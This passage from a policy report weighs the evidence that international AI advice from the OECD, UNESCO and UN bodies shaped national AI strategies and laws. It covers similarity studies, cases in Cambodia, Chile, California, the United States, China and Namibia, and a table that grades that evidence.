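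Cambodia shows how hard it can be to distinguish one UN adviser's work from another's. UNESCO's assessment recorded that the country did not yet have a finished AI strategy. The United Nations University reports that it made "substantive contributions" to Cambodia's strategy for 2025 to 2030. The UN Development Programme offers similar help, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 national assessments completed since 2024 and ten more under way. A poor country with a few officials working on AI might receive advice from all three and from the World Bank.

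Of these seven countries, only Chile has published a policy that reportedly followed the assessment's recommendations. Laos has promised to do the same, and El Salvador's case is uncertain. UNESCO and the press are more likely to publicise successes than failures, so these seven cases cannot show how often the assessments work.

### What studies of similarity have found

If international advice were shaping national strategies, those strategies should become more alike. Faveri and Bhasin tested for similarity in the largest recent study. They searched for strategies from 205 states and territories, then excluded those that were not public or not in English. This left 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and a group of Nordic and Baltic countries. They recorded whether each goal, method and principle was present or absent in each document.

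Of the 74 national strategies, 71 included support for research, 68 included the ethical use of AI, and 59 set a goal of becoming a leader in AI. Only 23 made human rights a goal, and fewer than 30 focused on laws and regulation or encouraged public consultation.

The OECD and UNESCO both ask governments to protect human rights. If governments had based their AI policies on this advice, human rights would probably have appeared as a goal more often. Governments may have accepted the general language of ethics but left out the commitments that would limit them, much as rival states did in the summit declarations.

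Faveri and Bhasin measured resemblance and did not test what caused it. A government can want a strong AI industry without advice from the OECD or the UN. Their method may also exaggerate agreement, because they counted an updated strategy as an additional document, and a country's second strategy is likely to resemble its first. They also left out texts that were not in English, which may have excluded some of the countries least exposed to OECD ideas.

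African countries' AI strategies matched the African Union's more closely than EU members' strategies matched the EU's. But the African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, after Mauritius, Egypt and others had written their own. Those earlier national strategies may have influenced the African Union's, which may in turn have influenced later ones, such as Kenya's in 2025.

The 2026 study *What Does AI Success Look Like?* analysed 13 international AI policies, guidelines and regulations published between 2018 and 2025. It used close reading and a computer program that groups passages by topic, and found ten themes in areas such as risks, uses and governance. It left national policies for later work, so it cannot show whether governments adopted those themes.

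None of these studies tests whether the High-level Advisory Body, the International AI Safety Report or the Scientific Panel changed national policy. Researchers could investigate this with the method used on American school guidance, searching laws and strategies for phrases from each report and then checking earlier drafts to see who used them first.

### The three newer bodies

Governments acted on the High-level Advisory Body's work mainly at the UN, where they created a panel and a dialogue like those it had proposed. Its effect on national policy is unclear. Its reports came too late to explain the EU's AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, shortly before the body published its interim report, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, the month before the final report. National strategies written since then could have used the body's ideas, but most of its recommendations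 were about what the UN should build, so they offered less for lawmakers to copy than the OECD's definition of an AI system.

The International AI Safety Report contains material that national regulators could use, including an account of what frontier models can do and how well safeguards work. The clearest example of its use is in California, where many of the leading American AI companies are based. In 2025 an expert group appointed by the state's governor drew on the report's classification of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. California's legislators then referred to the group's work in a law they passed that September, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

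This links the report to a law on frontier AI, but only weakly. The Californian experts used many other sources, and legislators had been trying to regulate frontier models since 2024. It is also a state law, not a national one. References by the British government would be even weaker evidence of influence, because Britain commissioned the report and its AI safety institute provides the staff.

The Scientific Panel published its preliminary report only five months ago. IISD describes it as an evidence base on which governments can build policy, but that is a hope about how it will be used. The Indian Express argued that the Panel's figures on computing power strengthened the case for India's investment in its own AI infrastructure. India had already approved that programme in March 2024, so the Panel could at most have added to the case for it.

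It is too early to judge the Panel's influence fairly, because even successful advice takes longer than five months to become law. The bill containing the OECD definition came before Congress about ten months after the OECD adopted the definition, and took effect another ten months later. That was fast for a law, and the bill borrowed only a definition.

Table 13 grades the evidence that each source of advice influenced national policy. "Strong" means that dated texts show a government changed what it wrote. "Moderate" means that governments credit the advice but other explanations remain likely.

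Table 13. Evidence that international advice changed policy within countries

| Source of advice | Best-documented use | Kind of evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | The US law of 2020 and the EU AI Act | Borrowed wording, and a stated reason in the EU | Strong on what laws cover, weak on what they require |
| OECD Principles | Strategies in Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye | Stated reasons, mostly self-reported | Moderate |
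| UNESCO Recommendation and assessments | Chile's updated policy and Laos's planned strategy | Reported use of recommendations, and a stated reason | Moderate in a few developing countries |
| High-level Advisory Body | Creation of the UN panel and dialogue | Decisions taken at the UN | Unclear for national policy |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert advice behind California's law | Citation at one remove | Weak |
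| Scientific Panel | Public debate about computing power | Comment in the press | Too early to grade |

### The United States and China

The Trump administration's main statement of AI policy is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It names the UN and the OECD among the international bodies that have proposed frameworks for AI, and says too many such efforts favour burdensome regulation or reflect Chinese influence. Six months earlier, Trump had signed an order that defined AI in words from the OECD. The order took the definition from an American law, so his officials may not have known where it originated. Advice can therefore outlast a government's support for the organisation that gave it, at least once it is part of domestic law.

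American specialists also use OECD material. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, cited the OECD's explanation of its definition of AI in a 2025 report on regulating AI. The federal standards agency took its definition of "AI actors" from the OECD in 2024. These technical borrowings are useful, but neither imposes any requirement on companies.

China's plans are much more favorable to the UN. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supported the UN panel and dialogue. A month later, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan, which is mostly about spreading AI through the economy, backed a leading role for the UN in global governance. In these passages China supports the UN as a place to negotiate, which is different from using UN experts' advice to write Chinese law.

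It also seems unlikely, given the dates, that supporting the UN changed China's domestic rules. China issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, three months before Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body. Since September 2025 it has required companies to label AI-generated content, but this requirement built on its 2022 rules for synthetic media. Ideas have moved more visibly from China to the UN, as when the General Assembly resolution of July 2024 drew on Beijing's governance initiative.

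UN advice can still reach Chinese officials. Zhang Linghan, one of the two members of the High-level Advisory Body listed under China, led a group of scholars who published a draft AI law in March 2024. The draft was not a government bill, and she was an expert on Chinese AI law before she joined the UN body, so her UN work may have had little influence on it. Chinese officials say little about why they choose one rule over another, so outsiders could easily miss advice that officials received privately.

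### Who needs the advice

The argument that international advice matters is strongest for countries that cannot test AI for themselves. The Scientific Panel found that most governments lack staff with the necessary skills. According to NBC Namibia, UNESCO's assessment of Namibia was the country's first structured study of how to develop and govern AI. It found no laws on how the state should buy AI systems. Namibia is still preparing its strategy and has few other studies of its own situation to consult, so the assessment could easily shape what the government does.

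The common evaluation methods that Chatham House recommends would also give each of these governments better evidence than it could produce alone. But this kind of influence mostly affects how countries buy and use AI, not how American and Chinese companies develop it.

The governments that oversee frontier developers have sources of information besides UN advisory bodies. The US government restricted foreign access to Mythos after Anthropic described what the model could do, and it can ask American companies for details that no UN expert has seen. The Scientific Panel had to rely partly on what Anthropic published. The United States and China also respond to incidents and to each other, as when they agreed on the incident channel after the break-in at Hugging Face.

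International advice could still help Washington and Beijing with the details, as the ozone panels did. Neither has said publicly what counts as an AI incident, but the OECD has published a definition and a common reporting format. China is not an OECD member and might reject its wording, but at the G20 in 2019 it accepted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. If the two governments ever publish a threshold for their channel, comparing it with the OECD's texts would be a simple way to check whether international advice had reached them.
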